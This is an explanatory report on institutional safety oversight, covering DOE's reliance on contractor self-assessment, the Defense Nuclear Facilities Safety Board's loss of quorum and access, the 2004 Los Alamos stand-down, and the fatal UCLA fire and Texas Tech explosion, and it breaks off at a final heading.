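Under DOE's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016), a contractor that reliably finds and fixes its own problems can expect lighter oversight, because its assurance system helps DOE "determine the necessary level of Federal oversight". Site offices adjust how often and how closely they review each kind of work. DOE's guidance sets a minimum level of oversight whatever the contractor's record, and the most hazardous nuclear facilities still get priority.

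This is a sensible way to use a small staff. An inspector who repeats a competent contractor's audit learns little and could have spent the week at a site with worse problems. The arrangement also gives contractors a reason to run good audits.

However, DOE judges an assurance system largely from the contractor's own records. A contractor could earn the same lighter oversight with less effort by recording fewer problems or rating them as minor. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, one cleanup contractor identified 2,734 problems in the 2024 fiscal year and 1,908 in 2025. Like the drop in DOE's occurrence reports, this 30 percent fall could mean that fewer problems occurred or that fewer were recorded. Any overseer that relies mainly on the records of the organisation it oversees has this difficulty, including an outside auditor of an AI lab.

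DOE could test a contractor's assurance system by comparing the contractor's records with what DOE's own inspectors find. Suppose inspectors find 20 problems without consulting those records, and the contractor had already recorded 15 of them. The contractor is probably catching about three-quarters of such problems, or somewhat fewer, since both sides are likely to notice the same obvious ones. This test requires inspectors who spend time where the work is done, so DOE can safely cut inspections only if it keeps enough of them to check the contractor's records.

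### The audit of three cleanup sites

GAO examined how well this arrangement worked at three sites where contractors clean up waste from weapons production and nuclear research, under contracts worth between $2.1 billion and $10 billion each. The auditors read contracts, self-assessments and performance evaluations, interviewed DOE officials and the contractors, and visited the Idaho site. They chose the three contracts deliberately rather than at random, so the results may not hold for other sites. At Los Alamos, one of the three sites, the cleanup contractor is a different company from the one that runs the laboratory.

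| Site | DOE site office's verdict on the assurance system, 2021–2022 | Problems that the auditors cited |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Effective | In a sample of 33 serious problems, the contractor had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 |
| Idaho | Effective | Fifteen radiological incidents in eight months put workers at risk of overexposure |
| Los Alamos | No verdict | Staff at three nuclear facilities lacked proper qualifications, and a stop-work order delayed waste disposal by 90 days |

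The Idaho incidents began in June 2024, well after the period the verdict covered, so they don't prove it was wrong at the time. But the site offices had described poor performance in the same documents that called the systems effective. The Idaho office mentioned a serious violation of the rules for controlling hazardous energy, and the Hanford office reported planning so poor that DOE had formally demanded a corrective action plan.

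None of the three offices had defined what makes an assurance system effective or set criteria for judging one. The Board had pointed out this gap in 2022, and DOE had agreed to develop criteria, but in January 2026 officials at the cleanup office's headquarters knew of no concrete steps to do so. Without criteria, DOE could count the Idaho incidents as either a success or a failure of the assurance system. Most occurred in routine work, when people ignored boundaries or did not wear radiation monitors. An Idaho official cited them as an example of the system exposing a bad trend, but 15 incidents occurred before anyone identified the trend.

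Headquarters had not known about the Idaho incidents. The site office had included them in a quarterly report, but headquarters did not routinely look for trends in such reports. Its own tracking system listed 64 problems from 2024 and 2025 across all the cleanup sites, none of them at Idaho. Headquarters had not carried out its planned assessments of the site offices since 2020. Sites were also difficult to compare because contractors and DOE offices rated problems on different scales. Hanford's office had introduced common terms for its contractors in 2022, which let it compare them.

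The financial incentives were weak. At Los Alamos, the part of the contractor's fee that covered management, including the assurance system, was about $278,000 in 2022, or about 0.13 percent of the roughly $219 million the contractor received in funding each year. Contracting officers at the three sites could not recall marking a contractor down for its assurance system. In 2023 DOE listed better participation in the system as one of the Los Alamos contractor's strengths. That same year, a review commissioned by the contractor's senior managers found that staff were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor.

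This evidence supports the objection to the bargain, but it also shows that self-assessment can be candid. The contractors' own reviews found the problems that had been badly closed out at Hanford and the pressure on staff at Los Alamos. DOE's larger failure was not acting on such findings when it judged the systems or set the fees.

Officials at the cleanup office expect to rely more on assurance systems because they are short of staff. The office lost a third of its employees between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, and 62 percent of the positions at its Los Alamos site office were vacant. Under the 2016 policy, a contractor was supposed to earn lighter oversight by proving that its self-assessment worked, but a staff shortage would lighten oversight whether or not the contractor had done so.

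DOE accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. It plans to have criteria for assurance systems in use by the end of 2027 and, by the end of 2028, to assess how well its site offices oversee those systems.

### The Board loses its quorum and much of its access

By law the Board has five members. From January 2025 it had only two, too few for a quorum (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). Its acting chairman left that October (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025), which left Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, as the only member. The Senate had received no formal nominations from the president by November 2025 (DNFSB OIG, 2025).

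The Board's staff kept inspecting sites and writing reports, and Lee could use the powers the Board had delegated to its chair. But the Board needs a quorum to issue a formal recommendation, which DOE must publicly accept or reject. Integrated Safety Management began with one of these recommendations, so losing the power to issue them is serious.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to information deteriorated soon afterwards. The Board reported no denials to Congress for the first half of 2025, and delays but no formal denials for the second half. In July 2026 it listed eight explicit denials in six months and described its problems with access as the most significant in its history.

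One denial concerned the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, where NNSA had permanently exempted two projects from the safety-basis rules. NNSA refused to give the Board the specialists' reviews that supported the exemptions, saying they were for internal use. It also stopped supporting a review of electrical testers at Pantex while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. Technicians use these testers on nuclear explosives, where stray electrical energy could be very dangerous.

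Much of the dispute goes back to a memorandum that two senior DOE officials signed on 10 March 2026. According to DNFSB (2026), the officials asserted that the Secretary of Energy can refuse the Board access by deciding that a matter is outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Board replied that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board itself considers necessary. It reads the law as allowing the Secretary to refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties.

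NNSA also argued that some meetings and reports were "pre-decisional", meaning that officials were still deliberating, and that others dealt largely with facilities outside the Board's remit. These reasons have some merit, because officials may speak less freely about unfinished plans when an outside reviewer is listening, and the Nevada site does work that the Board does not oversee. But NNSA had allowed the Board's staff to attend some of these meetings for a decade. And if an organisation decides which facts are relevant to its overseer, the overseer has no good way to discover a mistake in that decision.

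Some DOE officials said the requests went unanswered because the Board lacked a quorum. The Board replied that DOE must cooperate whether or not the Board has a quorum, and that the law lets the Board delegate functions to its staff.

A similar dispute began in 2018, when DOE adopted a policy that the Board's staff said made it harder to get information, including documents about the plutonium building at Los Alamos. DOE officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety (Insurance Journal (2018)). Congress later directed the two agencies to write an agreement on access, which they signed in 2022. The Board considers many of the 2026 restrictions inconsistent with that agreement. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* reports that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November (Neugeboren (2026)).

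It is hard to say whether any of this has made the sites less safe. In October 2025, The Spokesman-Review quoted a GAO official who had seen no evidence that safety had eroded while the Board lacked a quorum. But serious accidents are so rare that a few months without one is only weak evidence of safety, and most of the denials came later.

### Project Velocity

While the Board was losing access, DOE was rewriting the rules the Board monitors. The effort, first called Project Velocity, dates to a memorandum of 17 October 2025. In May 2026 a deputy director of Los Alamos told the county council that DOE was reviewing roughly 80 orders, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). He said the aim was to deliver what the nation needs more efficiently and at a reasonable cost.

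At a conference in January, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had argued for rewriting DOE's orders. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that opposes the rewriting, they said that DOE usually writes rules in response to particular incidents and then struggles to remove them, even when they have become a burden. They also said that earlier reforms had dealt only with the easy cases. The directors wanted oversight to depend more on risk, with commercial standards for work with low enough hazards.

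Rules could accumulate in this way because officials are under pressure to act after an accident, and a new requirement at every site is a visible response. An official who later removes the requirement may be blamed for the next accident, but will get little credit for the hours that scientists save.

Tri-Valley CAREs replied that the incidents were often serious accidents or security breaches that had exposed real weaknesses, and credited the resulting rules with making the sites safer. The group is right that accidents prove a hazard is real, but they do not prove that the rule written afterwards controls it, and the repeated glovebox fires at Los Alamos are a reason for doubt. DOE could have answered both sides by publishing, for each order, which accidents led to it and why the new version would still guard against them. In September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators unanimously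 approved letters complaining that DOE had made its changes without enough transparency about their "technical and experiential basis" (nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026)).

DOE announced the new directives on 13 August 2026. It said it had worked with laboratory leaders and subject experts, and was acting on more than three decades of recommendations about unnecessary complexity from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. It also promised to keep oversight strong. But GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, published in July, noted that for over 30 years GAO had also been reporting inadequate oversight of the contractors. Both criticisms can be true, because a department can write too many rules and still do too little to check whether they are followed.

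Counts of the changes differ, for reasons that are unclear. Berkeley Lab (2026) put the first phase at about 58 directives, 34 of them in its own contract. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 46 revised and four cancelled. DOE has since renamed the effort the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. The mention of a first phase suggests that more changes will follow.

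Several of the changes reduce outside checks. DOE narrowed its order on readiness reviews and removed the occurrence-reporting order from at least one laboratory's contract. DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), approved on 5 August, bars the department's own independent office, the Office of Enterprise Assessments, from repeating an assessment that someone else carried out in the previous 12 months or plans for the next 12. The office also "shall not duplicate any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". Those systems cover all of a contractor's operations, so a strict reading would leave the office very little to examine.

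The order also allows a more generous reading. It still directs the office to evaluate assurance systems and prioritise the most dangerous work, and lets it pursue material concerns about the quality of earlier assessments, so the office could probably repeat its 2024 review of how contractors classify problems. But a manager who wanted to avoid such a review now has better grounds to object, and the Deputy Secretary settles disputes over scheduling. The office must also coordinate with the DOE organisations it has reviewed before it briefs the Board. The office published three safety reports on 21 October (Department of Energy), but much of that work probably began under the old order.

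In a separate change, the Secretary directed DOE in March 2025 to let officials delegate approval of construction projects costing up to $300 million. The Office of Science has since given laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, authority over 20 projects at nine laboratories. Its officials expected this to save time and money. GAO warned that the delegation could reduce federal oversight, and that fewer independent reviews could let problems go unnoticed for longer. GAO also found that too little time had passed to judge the results.

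DOE had also stopped using its established process for comments on draft directives, through which the Board and DOE's own safety experts could respond to proposed changes. The Board asked for the drafts in March 2026 and told Congress in July that it had not received large numbers of them. The laboratories, by contrast, had a say in the new rules. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), which introduced a briefing with a former chair of the Board, described the initiative's apparent purpose as weakening safety regulation and oversight. The directors' complaint about accumulated rules is a more charitable explanation and may well be sincere, but it does not explain why DOE withheld the drafts.

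Murray and Kaptur wrote to DOE's acting inspector general on 20 November to ask whether contractor staff had proposed or drafted any of the new wording, and whether cutting costs was the main motive (Senate Appropriations Committee). They also asked how far the changes weaken DOE's legal authority and technical ability to oversee its contractors. They requested a briefing within 30 days on the scope and timing of the investigation.

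## The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos and the scientists who opposed it

In July 2004, Los Alamos director G. Peter Nanos ordered a stand-down of nearly the whole laboratory, which the University of California then ran. A stand-down halts work for safety or security reasons until a site meets set conditions. Nanos blamed staff who flouted the rules. The last activities restarted ten months later, and by then many scientists no longer trusted their managers.

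### From missing disks to a full halt

On 7 July, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. When Los Alamos lost track of ten disks the previous December, officials stopped only some computer operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

On 14 July, Nanos called the whole staff to a briefing and told them to follow safety and security procedures. Soon afterwards, a laser burned a hole in a student's retina. The next day, Nanos stopped all work with removable classified disks, and the Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, alleged "widespread disregard of security procedures" (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry*, 2004). On 16 July, Nanos halted everything except critical activities.

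It is unclear how much the laser accident influenced Nanos. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) records that he consulted NNSA on 15 July about a laboratory-wide halt in response to the safety and security incidents. But Odom wrote in *Los Alamos Laser Eye Injury Investigation* that Nanos learned of the accident only on the morning of the 16th. If both dates are right, he was planning the wider halt before he knew about the student. Senior managers told GAO that they were mainly concerned about a longer decline. The laboratory had reported 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002.

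Nanos told the staff that powerful people in Congress thought scientists couldn't be trusted to run a high-security laboratory. He invited anyone who considered the rules silly to resign, and added, "If I have to restart the Laboratory with 10 people, I will."

### Restarting by level of risk

Managers and NNSA's site office divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level.

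| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Who approved the restart | Share restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | An associate director | 75% by 31 July, all by 18 August 2004 |
| 2 (moderate) | 25 | Light laboratory work | Nanos and NNSA's site manager | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December |
| 3 (high) | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | Nanos and NNSA's site manager | 21% by 25 October, 47% by 16 December, 78% by 3 February 2005 |

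For low-risk work, supervisors met with each employee individually to confirm that they were committed to the rules. Groups doing riskier work assessed their own hazards, and a board of senior managers and federal officials checked the results. The most hazardous activities also needed an independent review of the facility, and work with classified disks needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy. The groups found 430 problems to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait.

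Managers allowed some urgent work, including explosive tests for weapons programmes, to continue throughout the shutdown under special NNSA oversight. Office staff had to wait for permission to resume routine administration. If closer supervision was enough for explosive tests, it is hard to see why office work had to stop, except to make every employee attend the meeting with a supervisor.

### The bill

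The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to operate, so these figures equal about three and ten weeks of its spending.

The estimates differ mainly because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. The laboratory estimated the share of each group's work at each risk level and stopped counting each share as lost once that work restarted. NNSA counted a group's entire payroll as lost until its last activity resumed. Suppose a group cost $10,000 a day and spent a tenth of its time on high-risk work. Once the group's other work had restarted, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day as lost and NNSA would still count $10,000.

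The laboratory also left out the cost of support staff who had resumed work while the projects they served were still idle. Including them would have raised its figure to about $155 million, so the real cost was probably between that and $370 million. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* (2005) gave a range of $127 million to $500 million.

Taxpayers paid nearly all of the cost of the shutdown. NNSA proposed to make the university pay $14.3 million, including the payroll for the first two days. Joe Barton, who chaired the House committee that oversees energy, supported the shutdown but objected to dividing the cost this way (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*).

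Almost all the delayed programmes had recovered by September 2005, according to their managers. But the weapons programmes kept most of their delivery dates by dropping some tests and leaving less time to analyse the results of others. The halt therefore used up slack in their schedules, which would have made it harder to stop again if a test had gone wrong. It also delayed work at other sites. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, a weapon component, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part.

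### The disks that never existed

By mid-August 2004, news reports suggested that the disks had never existed (Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004)). NNSA confirmed this on 28 January 2005. The laboratory had issued 12 bar codes to a group that needed only 10, and the two spare codes had gone onto the master inventory. A separate FBI investigation supported the finding, according to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*.

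NNSA still cut the university's fee. AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) puts the cut at $5.8 million, while Physics Today puts it at $5.1 million. NNSA had good reason, because a laboratory that lists disks it never made could also miss a real loss. But the fault was in record-keeping and did not show that scientists had been careless with secrets. Laboratory officials told GAO that employees had broken procedures and tried to cover up the loss. Employees may have done so after the count came up short, but the disks had never existed.

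### Did the accident record show a "cowboy culture"?

Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, tested the charge of a "cowboy culture" against injury statistics. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004), he compared the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 person-years of work. He gave the figures in a later reply in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (Holian, 2005). The rate at Los Alamos had fallen from 5.6 in 1997 to 1.9 in 2000. It was 1.9 again in 2003, when the rate was 3.3 at Livermore, 3.2 at Sandia and 2.3 at Oak Ridge.

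McAtee (2005), the laboratory's head of safety, disagreed. In *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, he compared Los Alamos with all 27 of DOE's research contractors, whose average was 1.7. Holian's comparison is fairer, since many of those contractors do less dangerous work. McAtee also argued that progress had reversed since 2001, but this depends on the correct figure for that year. He gave 1.5, while Holian's figure of 1.8 would mean that the rate had been nearly flat. Herbert (2005), who advised the laboratory on safety, wrote under the same title that its performance was good but had plateaued, with 250 to 300 significant injuries a year.

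Holian's data came from a Department of Energy database with known errors. The department's *Report on the Department's Reporting of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, an audit of ten contractors, found many mistakes in the number of working days lost. Holian used the number of injuries, which had smaller errors. One contractor at Hanford had left out eight of 157 cases. The auditors did not test Los Alamos, but an error of that size would raise its injury rate only from 1.9 to 2.0, still far below Livermore's.

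Holian's argument is weaker on serious accidents. He wrote that Los Alamos did better than Livermore and Sandia on these too, but gave no figures. The Board's reviewers had counted far more serious accident investigations at Los Alamos than at either of the other labs, though its work was more dangerous. An injury rate also leaves out near misses. In March 2004 a mobile crane at Los Alamos hit an overhead power line and nearly killed the workers. If none of them needed treatment, the accident would not have changed Holian's figures.

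The record gives some support to Nanos's worry about safety, but much less to his claim that Los Alamos had an unusual culture. GAO's *Nuclear And Worker Safety* (2007) counted nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses at the three weapons laboratories since 2000 and found relatively lax attitudes toward safety procedures at all three. Sandia also searched for a missing classified disk in 2004 (Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk*).

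Holian also reported that injuries increased during the halt. The rate was 2.0 for January to June 2004 and 2.5 for January to September. If people worked similar hours throughout, the rate for July to September must have been about 3.5. With roughly 14,000 employees, that is about 120 injuries in three months instead of the expected 70, too large a difference to be chance. Holian blamed stress and the rush to meet deadlines for restarting. People may instead have begun to report minor injuries they had previously ignored.

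### What the laser investigation found

Management's best evidence was the laser accident. The scientist in charge had worked at Los Alamos for 23 years and won four national research awards. The student was a chemistry undergraduate who had never worked with lasers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laser investigation safety report lists failures* (2004).

The PI wanted to see dust particles floating in a vacuum chamber. He planned to light them with the white flash lamp inside a powerful laser, and believed he had disconnected the part that made the laser fire. He looked through the chamber's rear window without eye protection, saw the particles and invited the student to look. But the laser was firing, and investigators later measured pulses more than 800 times the safe limit at the likely position of her eye.

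When the student described a flash and a floating spot, the PI suggested that they keep working. Half an hour later he drove her to the clinic. He insisted there that the laser had been off, and the staff recorded the injury as unrelated to work. Senior managers learned of the accident only late the next day. By then the PI had asked both of his students to sign the safety form for the experiment and backdate it by more than two weeks.

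This was rule-breaking of the kind Nanos had described, and it was habitual. A colleague had warned the group about eye protection and the door interlocks, which should have shut the laser down when someone entered. The students wore their glasses for a while, but the PI ignored the warning. People who worked closely with the PI had copied his habits.

But the investigators called the PI's conduct the direct cause and management's failure to monitor it the primary cause. The acting group leader had not walked through the laboratory in his six months in the post, and his predecessor had not visited it either. The group leader and a laser safety officer had approved a work plan with steps as vague as "Set up the experiment". The PI's managers had assumed he worked safely because he was an excellent scientist with no previous accidents. Asking careless scientists to resign would not have corrected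 this failure of line management.

Other laboratories had the same problem. *SOR 2005-01* (2005), a DOE report, describes a graduate student at Brookhaven who burned both retinas in September 2003 while working alone without eye protection. His PI had never registered the laser with the safety officer.

### The loss of trust

Some staff had resented safety rules before the halt. A 2001 report to management found that employees saw excessive requirements as an obstacle to their science. By late July 2004, some cars in Los Alamos had a bumper sticker reading "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone" (Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004)).

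The shutdown made staff much more distrustful of managers. When Holian's article appeared in Physics Today, 59 percent of the magazine's 414 subscribers at the laboratory did not receive the issue. The laboratory denied blocking it, and nobody has shown that managers did, but almost everyone assumed malice. Holian remarked that a couple of years earlier they would have blamed the mailroom.

In December 2004 Doug Roberts, a computer scientist at the laboratory, opened a blog called *LANL: The Real Story*. Employees used it, mostly anonymously, to attack Nanos and exchange news about the restart. The blog is poor evidence of how many people agreed with its contributors, since they were self-selected. Their anonymity suggests that some staff would not criticise Nanos under their own names.

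*Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reported that the laboratory had forced out five employees by September. An engineer with 28 years of service retired right after the July briefing because he feared for his pension, and Holian also decided to retire. Nanos left for a post at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in May 2005, the same month the last activities restarted.

The rule-breaking continued under the new discipline. In June 2005, two workers inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them did not tell managers for seven weeks despite having been in hospital. A year later, a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory (GAO, *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2008).

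### Why researchers resisted this halt

Scientists opposed the shutdown partly because of its scope. Before July, NNSA's site manager and the laboratory's managers had discussed a series of smaller halts at individual facilities but had not agreed on a plan. These would have spared most of the staff, who had done nothing wrong and whose work was mostly low-risk. A later director paused work only in the plutonium building in 2013, and OpenAI paused only part of its work in 2026.

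Nanos also accused people of wilful rule-breaking before anyone had established that a disk was missing or why the laser had fired. A director can't wait for proof before stopping dangerous work, and it was reasonable to stop the use of classified disks while staff counted them. But he could have ordered the same halt as a precaution and kept his credibility when the disks turned out not to exist.

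Far more people were blamed than investigated. The laboratory suspended 19 people, only four of them over safety (ISHN's *Los Alamos safety culture lacks accountability* (2004)), while Richter wrote in a letter to the American Physical Society that 12,000 were idled. Managers also needed those people's help, since the staff's own assessments found most of the problems to fix. Threats of dismissal could only add to employees' fear of reporting. A union official told the Los Angeles Times that employees had long failed to report missing items because they feared the consequences (*Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*).

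The formal terms of restart were fairly good, because each group knew its risk level and what it had to fix. But Holian wrote that Nanos had threatened to close the laboratory over any future safety or security infraction. No group could meet that condition, because it depended on thousands of other people never making a mistake. The threat also gave everyone a reason to keep quiet about small mistakes.

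Around 2007, under a new contractor, the laboratory set up safety teams led by workers. *Creating a strong safety culture* (Peabody, 2009) credited them with tremendous improvements. Peabody chaired the laboratory-wide team, so her assessment is not independent. The approach does fit Holian's advice that managers improve safety by listening to the people who do the work.

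## The accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech: the professor as the person responsible

After the laser accident at Los Alamos, investigators blamed managers for not checking on an admired scientist. At a university, checking on a professor may be nobody's job. A fatal fire at UCLA in December 2008 and an explosion at Texas Tech in January 2010 both happened in research groups led by professors who had very little supervision.

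### The fire at UCLA

Patrick Harran, a chemistry professor who had just moved to UCLA, hired Sheharbano Sangji as a research associate in October 2008. She had finished her first degree that May. On 29 December, aged 23, she was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid spilled onto her hands and body and caught fire. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat. The burns covered about 43 percent of her body, and she died 18 days later.

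Baudendistel (2009) reconstructed the accident for California's workplace safety agency in *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report*. Sangji was trying to draw about 53 millilitres into a 60-millilitre syringe, although accepted practice was to use a syringe that held at least twice the volume being transferred. The manufacturer recommended a needle one to two feet long, but hers was about two inches, so she could not clamp the bottle upright and had to tip it or lay it down. The manufacturer also told users to let nitrogen pressure fill the syringe, but people in Harran's group pulled the plunger by hand.

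Harran told investigators that a postdoctoral researcher had trained Sangji and that she had done the procedure about three times. Her notebook recorded one earlier run, at a third of the scale. The postdoctoral researcher could not recall what guidance he had given her and did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions, which Harran had at first described as the group's standard procedure. Sangji made many of the same mistakes he did, so she probably learned them from him. Harran called such knowledge "lore" that one generation of researchers passes to the next.

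Her previous employer, a chemical company, had trained her very differently. She watched her supervisor do each new experiment, repeated it with the supervisor present, and never worked in the laboratory without a more experienced chemist there. The company also issued her five lab coats, while Baudendistel found no evidence that UCLA had given her any. An ordinary coat might not have saved her, since a colleague's coat burned too when he tried to smother the flames with it. The manufacturer considered a fire-resistant coat the minimum.

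UCLA had received warnings. Two months before the fire, a safety officer inspected Harran's laboratories and reported people working without coats, gloves or eye protection. In 2007 a student without a lab coat had accidentally set himself alight with alcohol and spent about a week in hospital. About a week before Sangji's accident, an exploding flask burned and cut another student without a coat. The safety office knew that people in nearly all UCLA's laboratories went without protective clothing. Its former manager of chemical safety told Baudendistel that "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did".

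### The fine and the criminal charges

In May 2009 the state agency fined UCLA $31,875 for failures in training, record-keeping, clothing and the correction of known hazards. This first investigation found no wilful violations, according to Claims Journal (2012). After his criminal investigation, however, Baudendistel concluded that UCLA had "wholly neglected its legal obligations" and that Harran had knowingly exposed Sangji to a serious risk.

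In December 2011, prosecutors charged the university with three felonies and Harran with four. The Los Angeles Times (2018) described the case as probably the first US criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. LAist reported that UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs called the death a tragedy but not a crime. According to Scientific American, UCLA and Harran maintained that Sangji was a seasoned chemist who had chosen not to wear a lab coat. This defence was weak because neither her undergraduate adviser nor her previous employer knew of her having any experience with liquids that ignite in air, and because Harran should not have left the choice of clothing to her.

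In July 2012 prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against the university. Under the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, the university accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. It also accepted four years of stricter rules for its chemistry and biochemistry laboratories:

- New PIs had to complete safety training before running a laboratory.
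- For listed chemicals, the people with the most experience had to write the procedure, and the PI and everyone who used it had to sign it.
- The PI had to approve the procedure again if someone increased the scale beyond what it covered.
- At UCLA, nobody could handle liquids that ignite in air alone, and the safety office had to stop any activity that could imminently cause serious injury.

Sangji would have needed new approval under these rules to triple the size of her reaction. Enforcement was less strict, because an employee's violation counted as the university's only if the campus's vice chancellor for research learned of it and did not begin to correct it within 30 days. This gave the vice chancellor a reason not to ask about violations. To offset this, each campus's safety director had to certify compliance twice a year under penalty of perjury, and state inspectors could arrive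 unannounced.

Harran's case took longer. A judge ordered him to stand trial in April 2013 (Christensen, 2013, *UCLA professor to stand trial in death of assistant in lab fire*). In June 2014 he made a deal with prosecutors that required 800 hours of community service, summer chemistry teaching and a $10,000 payment to a burns centre. He accepted responsibility for the laboratory's conditions but did not admit guilt (The Scientist's *Agreement Reached in Lab Fire Case*). A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections (Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*).

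The university spent about $4.5 million on Harran's defence, according to Grant's *UC Spent Millions on Lab Death Case*. That was about 140 times the original fine. The case never went to trial, so it did not settle whether a US professor can be criminally liable for an unsafe laboratory.

### The explosion at Texas Tech

At Texas Tech, two PIs were studying new explosive compounds for a programme on detecting them. They had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch but communicated it only by word of mouth, expecting senior students to tell newer ones. None of the students who later spoke to investigators knew of a strict limit. They thought 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable.

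The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes how a fifth-year student and the first-year student he was mentoring made about 10 grams of a nickel hydrazine perchlorate compound, a hundred times the limit of 100 milligrams. They needed enough for a full set of tests. In one test a hammer falls on the sample, and each drop used 15 to 20 milligrams, so a 100-milligram batch would have lasted only five or six drops. They could have combined several batches, but worried that the batches would differ. The limit made the testing harder, and there was no written guidance on what to do in that situation.

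The students had found that small amounts of the product did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed the same of larger amounts. On 7 January 2010 the older student put about half the product in a mortar with hexane and gently broke up the lumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir it once more. It detonated, and he lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The mortar held roughly ten times the half gram that US Navy guidelines treat as enough to injure someone, though not permanently.

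The same research groups had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs, and the frightened student ran away. The group concluded only that a student should stay to inform the emergency services. In the other, a student confused two units and made 30 grams of an explosive. The PI found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the explosive into smaller amounts. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups or wrote a rule about scaling up.

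Safety staff often found violations in the chemistry department's 118 laboratories and reported them to the PI and the department chair, who often did nothing. The safety office could not close a laboratory, and its staff saw themselves as consultants. The office was part of the facilities office, under the vice president for administration and finance, and did not have to send its findings to the provost or the vice president for research, who had authority over the faculty. After the explosion, Texas Tech moved the safety office under the vice president for research.

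The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the research, had also missed an opportunity. Its agreement required committees to approve experiments on people, animals and recombinant DNA in advance, but not experiments with explosives. After the accident, the department required outside experts to review the laboratories' written procedures. All the universities in the programme voluntarily stopped their work on explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. The department had this influence all along because it could end the funding. It also had less reason than a university to protect a successful professor, though a funder only knows about the experiments that researchers describe to it.

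### How universities divide responsibility

In 2008, UCLA's safety policy assigned duties to the chancellor, vice chancellors, deans and department heads, but the laboratory manual gave PIs "the primary responsibility" for their staff and rooms. PIs had to train people, write procedures, choose protective equipment and check that staff used it. They also had to investigate accidents, including any that their own decisions had caused.

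Federal law puts the duty on the employer. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, a rule of the federal workplace safety agency, requires each employer to write its own plan for protecting laboratory workers, called a chemical hygiene plan. OSHA adopted this flexible approach in 1990 because laboratories use many chemicals in small amounts and often change what they do. California's version, which Baudendistel summarised, shows what goes into a plan:

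- written procedures for work with hazardous chemicals
- criteria for choosing protective measures, with extra protection for especially dangerous substances
- checks that fume hoods and other equipment work
- training and access to medical care
- a list of activities that need the employer's approval first
- a chemical hygiene officer and, if appropriate, a committee

The list of activities that need approval could have included scaling up an explosive. But OSHA defines a hazardous chemical by its effects on health, such as poisoning or cancer, and its rule covers explosives and liquids that ignite in air mainly through training requirements. Texas Tech copied this emphasis on health effects and required written procedures for substances that cause cancer, mutations or birth defects, but not for explosives. The PIs in the explosives project knew that the plan existed but had not read all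 of it.

Under the rule, the chemical hygiene officer provides "technical guidance". An employer may grant the officer the power to stop work, but does not have to.

The rule also protects only employees. A graduate student paid by the university to do research may qualify, but an undergraduate working for course credit usually does not. Even paid staff at a public university may have no protection, because federal OSHA does not cover state employees. Texas had not passed its own law to cover them, so Texas Tech had adopted its plan voluntarily. California did cover them, and prosecutors charged Harran with a wilful violation causing an employee's death, which is a felony. They probably could not have brought that charge if Sangji had been an unpaid student.

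### Should the professor be the person responsible?

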